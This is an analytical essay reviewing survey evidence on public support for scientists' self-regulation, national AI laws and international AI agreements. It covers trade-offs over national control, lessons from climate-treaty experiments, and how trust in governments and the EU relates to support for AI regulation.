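Scientists can also act quickly. For the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the organisers required researchers to include a statement about the impact of their work with each paper. After ethics advisers reviewed some of the submissions, the organisers rejected four papers on ethical grounds. They needed no legislation to do this, whereas the Council of Europe's convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature.

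Many researchers support such rules. In the 2019 survey, 59% agreed that machine-learning institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publishing it, including 20% who strongly agreed. These institutions included firms and governments as well as universities, so the proposal was partly for company self-regulation.

A conference can apply the same rule to authors in every country without waiting for governments to agree. This may appeal to the public, since international scientific organisations ranked above independent ones in the Bryson Gillette survey. But no known survey has asked people whether they prefer scientists' rules because they apply across borders or because scientists can write them faster than legislators can.

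### Power, conflicts of interest and consent

The main weakness of scientists' rules is that they do not bind companies. The NeurIPS conference can reject a paper, but it can't stop a firm from selling a product, and a firm that publishes nothing can ignore the conference. The Asilomar principles for AI have no penalties for violations.

Researchers do have some influence as employees. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, an American military project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In Zhang and colleagues' survey a year later, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Fewer might do so in practice, and a company can often hire replacements. Protest can also change one employer's decision without binding other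 firms.

Scientists may also have an interest in weak rules, because regulation can restrict their research or lower their employer's value. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, the highest share of any group it listed. Even more supported heavily regulated development, which means many must have supported both. Researchers who publish at leading conferences may be more cautious, since 68% of those Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 said AI safety should have a higher priority.

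People have suspected such conflicts of interest in other sciences. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 survey on genetically modified food in which Americans thought scientists were motivated more by concern for their industry than by concern for the public. Only 19% thought scientists understood the health effects of these foods very well, despite a scientific consensus that the foods were safe to eat. People can therefore lose confidence in specialists on one technology while still trusting scientists in general.

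The remaining objection is that scientists are unelected. Even a perfectly informed and impartial researcher has no special right to decide how much risk society should accept or whose jobs are worth protecting. *Regulating Genome Editing*, an article on a similar problem in biology, argues for a democratic process that includes patients, religious leaders, people with disabilities and the general public alongside scientists.

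Scheufele (2017) reports broad agreement among Americans that scientists should consult the public before applying gene editing to humans. Highly religious people and people who knew a lot about the technology disagreed about how well scientists could guide new technologies, but both groups wanted consultation. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the two groups also differed in how much they supported human gene editing, so wanting a public role was not simply a way of opposing it.

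In the 2020 AI survey, Calice and colleagues found that 65% wanted the public to have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology, while 28% agreed that scientists should be able to conduct research without consulting the public. These questions covered science in general, not AI alone. Although 55% considered science the best source of reliable knowledge, only 22% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, so at least 33% of respondents held the first view but not the second.

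## What terms and costs change support for an international agreement?

Support for international rules on AI falls when pollsters add that the respondent's own country would give up some control. Among international proposals, people prefer those that more countries join. Support may fall because people worry that rivals would cheat, or because they dislike giving up national control whatever rivals do. No known experiment on AI has separated these two explanations.

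### Support falls when Americans would lose control

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wanted to know what Americans would give up to get the AI rules they want. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then reconsidered them with costs attached, and finally chose between competing goals.

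Some questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at almost any mental task. The table combines the results that Fathom and Axios published.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Slow AGI development until the risks are better understood | 83% support |
| Use international coordination to manage the slowdown | 47% support |
| Use international coordination, with the United States giving up some control over its AI decisions | 34% support |
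| Choose between international coordination and full US control | 49% to 41% for coordination |

The larger fall in support, from 83% for a slowdown to 47% for international coordination to manage it, came before anyone mentioned control. At least 36% of respondents therefore supported a slowdown but not international coordination. Agreeing with a goal is easier than agreeing with a particular way to reach it, and these respondents may also have wanted a national or company-run slowdown, or been unsure.

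Mentioning the loss of control then lowered support by another 13 points, more than a quarter of what remained. Chance cannot explain a fall that large, because the standard error would be only about 2 points even if half the sample had answered each version.

The 49% who chose coordination over full US control are harder to reconcile with the 34%, because any alternative to full control means giving up some of it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% chose coordination but withheld their support when the question stated the loss of control. Some may not have noticed that loss until then. Others may have thought coordination was the better of the two options without liking it.

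Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. Fathom also found that the heaviest users of AI, who were somewhat more Republican, younger and more male than others, were the most willing to give up governance for speed. But in 2024, 71% of Republicans favoured the international treaty on large-scale AI described in the Maryland survey.

"Coordination" could also mean regular, non-binding meetings between regulators. The version in which the United States gives up some control is closer to a binding agreement, so the 34% may better indicate how many of Fathom's respondents would support a treaty if they knew little else about it.

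### Were the costs equally heavy?

Support for domestic priorities held up much better when Fathom attached costs to them, and Fathom reports that these costs barely changed the results. Support for accountability stayed at 87% despite the liability risks for companies, and 86% considered it important to verify that AI is safe "even if it slows innovation".

This does not show that Americans will accept greater burdens for national rules than for international ones, because the burdens were so different. Liability is only a risk and falls on companies, while the question presented giving up control as a certainty for the whole country. Respondents could also call accountability important without supporting any particular law, whereas the questions about coordination asked about support.

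People also disagreed about a domestic priority when Fathom made them choose between two goals. Child safety was the most popular principle, with 90% calling it very important, but the public was split between checking children's AI products before launch and releasing them faster with continued monitoring. Part of the difference in support between accountability and coordination may therefore come from whether the question made people choose between goals.

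The polling firm Change Research asked voters about a more serious drawback of national rules, that they might hand China the lead in AI. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered US voters surveyed in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules. Even with that risk, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, a majority chose stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development of AI, so these voters did care about competing with China.

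A later poll found less willingness to fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. The result may differ from Change Research's because that poll asked about stricter rules, which need not slow development much.

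Serious drawbacks can therefore divide opinion on domestic policy, but only about a third of respondents in Fathom's survey supported an international agreement that involved a loss of control. That could reflect how much Americans value control, or how little they expected to get in return for it. Slower innovation, the drawback in another Fathom question, probably mattered less to many people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of adults in the Associated Press and NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation.

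In RAND's survey, 72% of Americans rated national leadership as important, but leadership is different from national control. A treaty could preserve America's lead while limiting what American companies may build, or it could leave those companies free while allowing China to catch up. A fair comparison would present a national law and a treaty with the same content and the same cost, such as losing the lead to China.

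### Which terms do people prefer?

Fathom told its respondents what the United States would give up but little about what other countries would do. Gallego and colleagues varied the terms of the agreement in a conjoint experiment, in which 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China compared pairs of international proposals that differed in four ways. The polling firm Respondi conducted the survey between June and August 2024.

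| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the writing of the proposal | The United Nations, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

Broad participation increased support the most. Respondents in every country also preferred proposals led by the United Nations, and respondents favoured some forms of enforcement. Of the subjects an agreement could cover, protecting user data drew the most support.

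The preference for data protection is surprising because respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy. If so, people judge an agreement partly by how likely it is to succeed, not only by how serious the danger is.

The researchers presented the experiment's results as charts of marginal means, and no known paper gives exact estimates. The chart scales run from about 0.40 to 0.55 for Germany and Japan and are narrower for the other four countries, which suggests that the terms mattered most in those two countries. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* covers support for regulation in general, not the terms of a global agreement.

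Sampling error is small with so many respondents. Even if each person had judged only one pair of proposals, each number of countries would have appeared about 22,500 times, and its marginal mean would be accurate to within about 0.7 points.

Respondents also rated the proposals separately. Young and highly educated people were somewhat more likely to support most of the proposals they saw.

### The argument from rivals' compliance

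A national rule binds only a country's own firms. A treaty can also restrain foreign firms, but only if other countries comply. Someone who wants AI companies restrained might therefore support a treaty in principle but reject one they expect a rival country to break.

Suppose an American expects the United States to obey any treaty it signs. If China breaks the treaty, the result is much like that of a national law, with American firms restrained and Chinese firms free. The United States has also given up some control. If China complies, the danger is lower and the United States does not fall behind. This person should prefer the treaty to an equally strict national law when

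*p* × *G* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that rivals comply, *G* is the extra benefit if they do, and *K* is the value the person places on the control their country gives up. If *G* is three times as large as *K*, the treaty is better whenever the chance of compliance is above one in three.

People may therefore prefer national rules because they think rivals would cheat (low *p*) or because they care a great deal about national control (high *K*). Convincing evidence that rivals would comply would change the minds of the first group, but might not change the minds of the second.

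Respondents' preference for broad participation fits the argument from compliance well. An agreement covering 160 countries restrains more possible rivals than one covering 40, so *G* is larger. But respondents may have liked a long list of members because it suggests that the agreement is respectable.

The effect of enforcement on support is harder to interpret because inspectors and penalties make rivals more likely to comply but also apply at home, which reduces national control. Gallego and colleagues expected this conflict, noting that strong enforcement could make an agreement look more effective but that some populations might resist giving up sovereignty.

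The experiment compares domestic with global enforcement, which could help show whether people care more about compliance or national control. Domestic enforcement protects national control because each country polices itself, but it makes cheating easier than global enforcement does. If people clearly prefer global enforcement, they are probably more concerned about compliance than control. The general finding that people like some kinds of enforcement doesn't show which concern is stronger.

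American and Chinese respondents preferred proposals led by the United Nations to those led by their own governments, which is evidence against a strong attachment to national control. Li found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least, so distrust of their own governments doesn't explain the preference. They may want the United Nations to lead because they think a rival is more likely to accept its proposal. However, the body that leads the drafting of an agreement need not have any power afterwards, so respondents may have thought that choosing the United Nations gave up little control.

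### What climate agreements suggest

Climate policy raises a similar problem, because every country benefits when others cut emissions and is tempted to leave the cutting to them. Researchers have tested the terms of climate agreements for longer than those of AI agreements and have more detailed results.

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in the summer of 2012. Each respondent compared four pairs of agreements, which differed in cost, how countries would share it, how many countries took part, how much of the world's emissions those countries produced, who monitored them and what happened if they missed their targets.

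The number of participating countries strongly affected support, as it did in the AI experiment. Respondents were 9 points more likely to choose an agreement with 80 countries than one with 20, and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160. Cost mattered even more. Raising it from 0.5% to 1% of a country's GDP, or from about $53 to $107 a month for an average American household, lowered the chance of choosing an agreement by 10 points. None of the AI experiments on international rules included a cost like this.

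Two further results suggest why people want more countries to join. Among strong supporters of climate cooperation, support was 20 points higher for an agreement with 160 countries than for one with 20 countries, compared with 9 points higher among everyone else. These strong supporters have the most to gain from an agreement that works. Respondents also played a game in which they could give part of a gift card to another person. Those whose gifts depended more on what the other person gave were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in the agreement, which suggests that fairness also matters.

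Support for sanctions was more limited. Bechtel and Scheve stated each sanction as a monthly amount per household, equal to 5%, 15% or 20% of what a household would pay under an agreement costing 2% of GDP. Each sanction can therefore be compared with an ordinary cost of the same size. Ordinary costs lowered support by about 2 points for every 0.1% of GDP.

| Sanction for missing the target | Size as a share of GDP | Effect of an ordinary cost of that size | Effect of the sanction |
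|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | −2 points | Slight increase |
| Medium | 0.3% | −6 points | −2 points |
| High | 0.4% | −8 points | −5 points |

People disliked large sanctions, but less than they would have disliked paying the same amount for certain. They may have expected their own country to meet its target and avoid the penalty. They may also have valued the pressure that sanctions put on other countries. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because every sanction applied to their own country as well as to others.

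The low sanction made agreements more popular in France and Germany but not in the United Kingdom or the United States. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), the published article on the experiment, confirms that more participating countries, lower costs and a low sanction generally raise support.

On average, people preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves, and this preference was strongest among strong supporters of climate cooperation. Among people less keen on cooperation, monitoring by the United Nations or Greenpeace lowered support for an agreement. Bechtel and Scheve suggest that these sceptics feared a biased monitor would push for deeper cuts. Some people may therefore worry about compliance, while others worry about outside control.

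### Does it matter whether others keep their promises?

A country can join an agreement and ignore it, so a preference for more members is only indirect evidence of how compliance affects support. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019) tested this more directly with about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Respondents had strong preferences about what other countries should contribute. But after randomly varying the information respondents received about other countries' behavior, the researchers concluded that broken commitments were unlikely to erode public support.

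This is a problem for the argument from compliance, because people may say they want other countries to do their share but support their own country's efforts regardless.

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) found that support for a domestic carbon tax rises modestly when other countries adopt one too. In an April 2019 survey of 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, 53% approved of the tax if only their own country introduced it, and 59% approved if other major economies did the same.

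The researchers also told some respondents how well experts expected the tax to work. Among those told that it would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, adding other countries barely changed approval. Among those told that it would prevent most of them, adding other countries raised approval from 57% to 62%. The first result suggests that people like joint action partly because they expect it to be more effective. But effectiveness alone should not have raised approval among people already told that the tax would work well, so fairness may explain that increase.

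A second experiment, which also included Americans, varied the costs to the respondent's country and to other major economies. Very high costs at home lowered the chance of choosing a policy by 25 points when other countries paid very little, and by 21 points when they paid a great deal. High costs for other countries therefore made high costs at home only slightly more acceptable.

Compliance could matter more for an AI treaty than for a climate agreement. A country that secretly builds more powerful AI could gain a military advantage over those that kept their promises, while one that ignores its emissions target saves money and adds to a problem that develops over decades. People who see AI as a race might therefore react strongly to evidence of cheating, even though compliance had only small effects in the climate experiments.

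### Do people object to losing control itself?

The competing explanation is that people dislike giving up national control even if every other country complies. Fathom's results provide some direct evidence for this. Support for coordination fell by 13 points when the question mentioned the loss of American control, although that wording did not suggest that rival countries were less likely to comply. Some respondents may still have thought about rivals, because "giving up control" could suggest letting China influence American decisions.

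Evidence from climate policy suggests that people don't object to global rules in general. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits to emit, and the money would fund an equal payment to every adult in the world. The researchers told respondents that the average person in these countries would lose money.

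Support for the scheme was still 54% among Americans and 76% among Europeans. Support for a national plan to redistribute income from the rich was almost the same, at 56% and 73%. In a separate experiment with political platforms, a small share of people liked a national climate policy and disliked the global one, but just as many preferred the global policy.

The scheme's stated cost was money, though, not national control. A better test is an earlier survey in which Fabre and colleagues asked people in 20 countries about a global democratic assembly on climate change. A majority supported the assembly in every country except the United States, where 48% were in favour. Americans may be more protective of national control than other people, in which case Fathom's result would be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

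Even Americans accept some loss of national control when they know what they would get in return. In the Maryland survey, most voters found the national sovereignty objection convincing, yet 77% favoured the treaty on large-scale AI. The treaty's inspections and guaranteed off-switch offered them much more than the vague "coordination" in Fathom's question.

Republican support can be high when an agreement requires nothing of the United States. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% supported President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9% opposed it.

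The question described Trump as able to "force them to agree to American rules". Those rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. Republicans could therefore support the agreement without worrying that China would be free to cheat or that America would lose control. They may also have been expressing support for Trump. The result shows that they do not object to every agreement with China, but it does not show which of the two worries matters more to them.

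### An experiment to separate the explanations

To learn how expected Chinese compliance and American control each affect support for an AI agreement, researchers would need to vary them independently. They could describe the same agreement to everyone but tell a random half that American intelligence agencies could reliably detect Chinese cheating, and the other half that they could not. Separately, they could randomly tell people either that American courts would make the final decisions about American companies or that an international body would.

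It matters that American agencies would detect cheating, because international inspectors would both improve compliance and reduce national control. The table shows how the results might look if only one of the explanations were true. The numbers are invented, except for the starting figures of 47% and 34%, which come from Fathom's survey.

| Could the US detect cheating? | Who has the final word? | Support if only compliance matters | Support if only control matters |
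|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | American courts | 47% | 47% |
| Yes | International body | 47% | 34% |
| No | American courts | 34% | 47% |
| No | International body | 34% | 34% |

Both explanations predict the same results in the first and last rows, so a survey that included only those versions could not show which explanation is right. ARI's question resembles the first row because it removed both worries. The explanations predict opposite results in the second and third rows. If both worries matter, support in each of those rows should fall between the highest and lowest figures.

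A sample of 2,000 people, about as many as in Fathom's survey, would be enough for such an experiment. With 500 people seeing each version, a 13-point difference between two versions would be about four times its standard error.

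## Do trust and foreign-policy views explain which form people prefer?

People who trust one institution to regulate AI tend to trust others as well, and little evidence suggests that distrust of a national government increases support for international rules. The main exception is Greece, where more people trust the EU to regulate AI than trust their own country to do so. No known survey has directly tested whether people who distrust their government are more likely to choose a treaty over a national law, so most of the evidence concerns trust itself.

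### Two hypotheses about trust

Political scientists have proposed two opposite links between trust in a national government and trust in international bodies. Under the compensation hypothesis, people who find their own government corrupt or incompetent want an international body to do the government's job. Under the congruence hypothesis, people's trust or distrust of their government carries over to international bodies.

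Congruence could arise in several ways. People who expect others to keep their word may trust institutions at every level. People who know little about international bodies may judge them by the government they know. National governments also have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and apply it at home, so someone who expects their government to fail at those tasks has a reason to doubt the treaty too.

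Both hypotheses predict that people who trust their government will be more favourable to national AI policy, but their predictions about a treaty differ, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Hypothesis | National policy: trusting people | National policy: distrustful people | Treaty: trusting people | Treaty: distrustful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 80% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
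| Full congruence | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Partial congruence | 80% | 50% | 75% | 60% |

In the last row, trust carries over, because trusting people support the treaty more than distrustful people do. Yet distrustful people support the treaty 10 points more than national policy, while trusting people slightly prefer national policy. A pollster who asked only which form people prefer would therefore see what looks like compensation. A proper test must measure both how much people trust an international body and whether they trust it more than their own government.

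Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet (2011), in *Institutional trust and multilevel government in the European Union*, argue that both hypotheses are true, one for individuals and the other for countries. In European Social Survey data, individuals who trusted national institutions also tended to trust European ones. But living in a country with trusted, well-performing institutions was associated with lower trust in the European Parliament, perhaps because people there have a higher standard for comparison.

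### Trust in 25 countries

The largest survey of trust in AI regulators is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries with at least some trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

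Pew did not ask about the United Nations or a treaty. The EU is the closest option on its list to an international body, although the EU's AI Act works much like a national law. The table shows the results for the nine EU members in the survey.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | EU minus own country | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 71% | +1 | 33% | 23% |
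| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 0 | 35% | 25% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 0 | 56% | 43% |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | +6 | 34% | 31% |
| Sweden | 55% | 54% | −1 | 25% | 15% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | −9 | 37% | 13% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 0 | 21% | 17% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | +5 | 32% | 33% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | +16 | 37% | 34% |

In countries where more people trust their own government to regulate AI, more people also tend to trust the EU, as congruence predicts. The correlation between the two columns is 0.90 out of a possible 1, and leaving out Greece barely changes it.

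The difference column looks more like compensation. Greeks trust the EU far more than their own country, and Italians and Spaniards trust it slightly more. *The Scale of Trust* (2022) notes that people across southern and eastern Europe generally trust the EU more than their national governments. On AI, the southern countries fit that pattern, but Hungary and Poland do not.

Greeks also trust the United States and China more than they trust Greece, so their answers show low confidence in their own state more than special attachment to the EU. They trust the EU less than people in any of the other eight member states do. Greece therefore resembles the invented example of partial congruence, in which distrustful people trust both levels less than others do, but the difference is smaller at the international level.

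National averages don't show whether the same people trust both institutions. In Germany, where the two trust figures are 70% and 71%, at least 41% of people must trust both. In Greece, between 16% and 38% must trust the EU but not their own country.

Pew's averages and the negative country-level result that Muñoz and colleagues found could also both be right, although they seem to conflict. Across the nine countries, trust in the EU is about 7 points higher for every 10 extra points of trust in the national government. That slope combines individuals' tendency to trust both levels of government or neither with any effect of living in a well-governed country. For example, if the individual tendency alone would raise trust in the EU by 9 points, living in a country with trusted institutions must lower it by 2. Separating the two effects requires each person's answers to both questions.

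Outside the EU, the link between trust in one's own country and trust in the EU is much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.36 across 16 countries. Low trust at home can go with high trust in foreign regulators, as in Nigeria, where 46% trust their own country, 72% trust the EU, and 79% trust each of the United States and China. It can also go with low trust in them, as in Brazil, where 36% trust their own country and 26% trust the EU. The EU is a foreign power to these respondents, and they have no vote in it, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would see a treaty their own country had helped to write.

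### Optimism about AI goes with trust in every regulator

People who trust one regulator tend to trust others, perhaps partly because those who like AI expect any regulator to manage it well. In Greece, 51% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their own country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were more concerned. More of each group trusted the EU to regulate it, at 62% and 30% respectively.

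The same pattern appeared in 19 of the 25 countries for trust in one's own country, and in 15 for trust in China. Excitement may lead people to trust regulators, or trust in regulators may make AI seem less worrying. A third factor, such as optimism about the future, could also explain both the excitement and the trust.

### Trust depends on party and age

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the places surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

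If compensation were at work, Democrats should have become keener on international rules after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, because they probably trusted the federal government less. In the University of Maryland surveys, however, Democratic support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 85% in February 2024 to 77% in August 2025. This is weak evidence, because the two samples differed and Democratic support for national rules fell as well, but it points towards congruence. The treaty question also asked about the United States working with other nations, which in 2025 meant the Trump administration would do the negotiating, so a treaty would not have let people bypass a government they distrusted.

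European party differences fit neither hypothesis neatly. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Hungary, 45% of Fidesz supporters trusted the EU on this, compared with 65% of opponents. Alternative for Germany was in opposition at the time and Fidesz was in government, so low trust in the EU did not depend on whether a person's own party held power. Both parties are hostile to EU authority, which explains the gaps more simply than a general tendency to trust or distrust.

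People seem to judge a foreign regulator partly by whether they sympathise with those who run it. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe generally trusted the United States more than other people did. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left.

Age matters most for trust in China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than those aged 50 or over did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted it, compared with 21% of the older group. Older people in several countries were also more likely to say they were unsure, which accounts for some of the difference. Younger people trusted the United States more in 10 countries, including Nigeria (82% compared with 65%). In most countries, younger people also viewed China more favorably in general, so the age gap is not specific to AI.

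### Americans and Chinese trust their own governments most

Pew did not survey people in China. *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys there and in the United States, which asked whom people trusted to lead efforts at global AI governance. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

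That task may explain why research institutes ranked below the American government, although other surveys have found that Americans trust scientists more than government on AI. A research institute can advise negotiators, but it can't commit the United States to an agreement or put pressure on China. The result was closer when Pew asked Americans whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, with 44% trusting their own country and 43% the EU. Only 13% trusted China.

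Both trust hypotheses leave out rivalry between countries. An American who trusts institutions in general may still distrust the Chinese government, and any treaty that restricted the most advanced AI would have to include China. General trust in international bodies would not be enough to win this person's support for such a treaty.

Li also found that people who supported international cooperation, or who thought AI was good for society, trusted many institutions more, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration could narrow the gaps in trust. The surveys can't show that such messages would work, because trust in other countries may lead people to support cooperation, rather than the reverse. An experiment could test this by showing the messages to a random half of respondents.

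### Trust in the EU predicts support for regulation in Spain

The surveys by Pew and Li measured trust, but a Spanish study also measured support for AI regulation. For *Las preferencias ciudadanas hacia la regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2026), Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues surveyed 1,269 adults online in April 2025, with quotas for sex, age and education. On a scale from 0 (totally opposed) to 10 (totally in favour), respondents rated a proposal to regulate the development and use of AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average rating was 6.9, and about a third of respondents gave the proposal a 10.

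The researchers then used a regression to estimate how support varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. In the table, brackets mark estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Characteristic | Scale | Change in support per extra point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the European Parliament | 0–10 | +0.095 | 0.045 |
| Trust in the Spanish Congress | 0–10 | (−0.007) | 0.045 |
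| Feeling that the EU shares one's values | 0–10 | +0.148 | 0.047 |
| Feeling that the Spanish government shares one's values | 0–10 | (−0.046) | 0.045 |
| Satisfaction with the Spanish government | 0–10 | (−0.053) | 0.039 |
| Preference for decisions by experts, not the government | 1–7 | +0.139 | 0.046 |
| View that authoritarian government is sometimes preferable | 1–7 | −0.119 | 0.048 |
| Left-right position (10 is furthest right) | 0–10 | (−0.036) | 0.034 |

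Someone with complete trust in the European Parliament would score almost 1 point higher on support for regulation than an otherwise similar person with none. In a separate model, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of opposing rather than favouring regulation by 0.83, so five extra points would cut those odds by about 60%.

Miranda Olivares and colleagues conclude that AI regulation in Spain draws its legitimacy more from the EU than from the national government. The evidence for this is stronger for shared values than for trust. The estimates for trust in the European Parliament and trust in the Spanish Congress differ by 0.102, but the standard error of that difference is at least 0.064 and probably larger, because trust in one is closely correlated with trust in the other. Chance could explain this gap. The gap between sharing the EU's values and sharing the government's is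 0.194, about three times its standard error on the same rough calculation.

Trust in the two parliaments is closely correlated, which is evidence for congruence. The researchers attribute this correlation to a general trust in institutions. The regression compares people with equal trust in the Spanish Congress, so the estimate for the European Parliament describes people who trust it more than one would expect from their view of national politics.

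The survey question also didn't specify a level of government. It presented AI regulation as one of several public policies or government actions, so respondents could have been thinking of Spanish law or the EU's AI Act. The study therefore shows who wants AI regulated, but not who would choose European or international rules over Spanish ones.

The best predictor was support for state intervention in the economy, with an estimate 13 times its standard error, while left-right position made no clear difference. The survey measured support for intervention with questions about guaranteed livelihoods, climate laws and rent control. These had the same introduction and scale as the AI question, so people who give every proposal a high score would make the link look stronger. Still, the contrast suggests Spaniards' views on AI regulation have more to do with what they want the state to do than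 with whether they call themselves left-wing.

The result on experts is also relevant to rules made by scientists. People who would rather have experts than the government decide what is best for the country were more supportive of AI regulation, which suggests that they do not see expert decisions as a reason to leave AI unregulated. However, the question was about decisions in general, not about whether scientists should regulate AI.

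### Perceived risk matters more than trust in the United States

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. It used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Two of the three questions about bans proposed a global ban, one on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans and the other on developing sentient AI. A global ban would presumably need an international agreement, so this is a rare chance to relate trust in government to support for something like a treaty.

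The table shows how trust in governments related to support for each policy. The first measure combines a direct question about trust with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The second uses only the direct question. All figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Measure of trust | Policy | No controls | Controlling for trust in AI companies and AI | Also controlling for perceived risk |
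|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions | Slowing AI | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Three questions | Bans | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Direct question only | Slowing AI | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Direct question only | Bans | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Without controls, people who trusted governments were no more supportive of restrictions than anyone else, and on the direct question they were less supportive. The relationship becomes positive only when the model compares people with similar trust in AI companies and AI systems. (The controlled models also take account of age, sex, income, education and other characteristics.)

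The reversal happens because people who trust governments usually trust AI as well, and people who trust AI see less need to restrict it. A simplified calculation with one control shows how this works. The estimate for government trust is

(*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) / (1 − *r*₃²)

where *r*₁ is the correlation between government trust and support for slowing AI (−0.05), *r*₂ is the correlation between trust in AI and that support (−0.46), and *r*₃ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust (0.39). The result is (−0.05 + 0.18) / 0.85, or about 0.15. Nobody's answers have changed, but the calculation now removes the part of government trust that goes with trust in AI.

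Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people who have the same view of the AI industry and its products. A politician who raised trust in government might also raise trust in AI companies, which could leave overall support for restrictions unchanged.

Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor than trust in government. A person one standard deviation higher on perceived risk was about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI on a 7-point scale, and about 1 point more supportive of bans. The corresponding figures for government trust, using the three-question measure, were about 0.25 and 0.2. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that seeing AI as risky leads people to support bans. People who already want AI banned may be more willing to agree that it is dangerous.

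These results do not support compensation, the idea that people who distrust governments want international action instead. If that were true, trust in governments should have predicted weaker support for the bans, most of which were global, than for slowing AI, where two of the three questions were about government regulation. With all the controls, trust predicted slightly more support for both. But respondents rated their trust in "governments" without being told which ones, and the global bans named no organisation that would enforce them.

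### Hawkish views matter less than views of AI

Foreign-policy views could affect opinion on treaties separately from trust. In the seven-country experiment, people who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty clearly preferred international AI rules. Attitudes to military force could also matter. Hawks, who readily accept the use of force, might oppose a treaty that limited their own country's weapons, or support one that limited an enemy's.

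*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compared hawkishness with general attitudes to AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

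Support for military AI was most strongly related to people's views of AI's benefits to society. Each extra point on the 7-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries.

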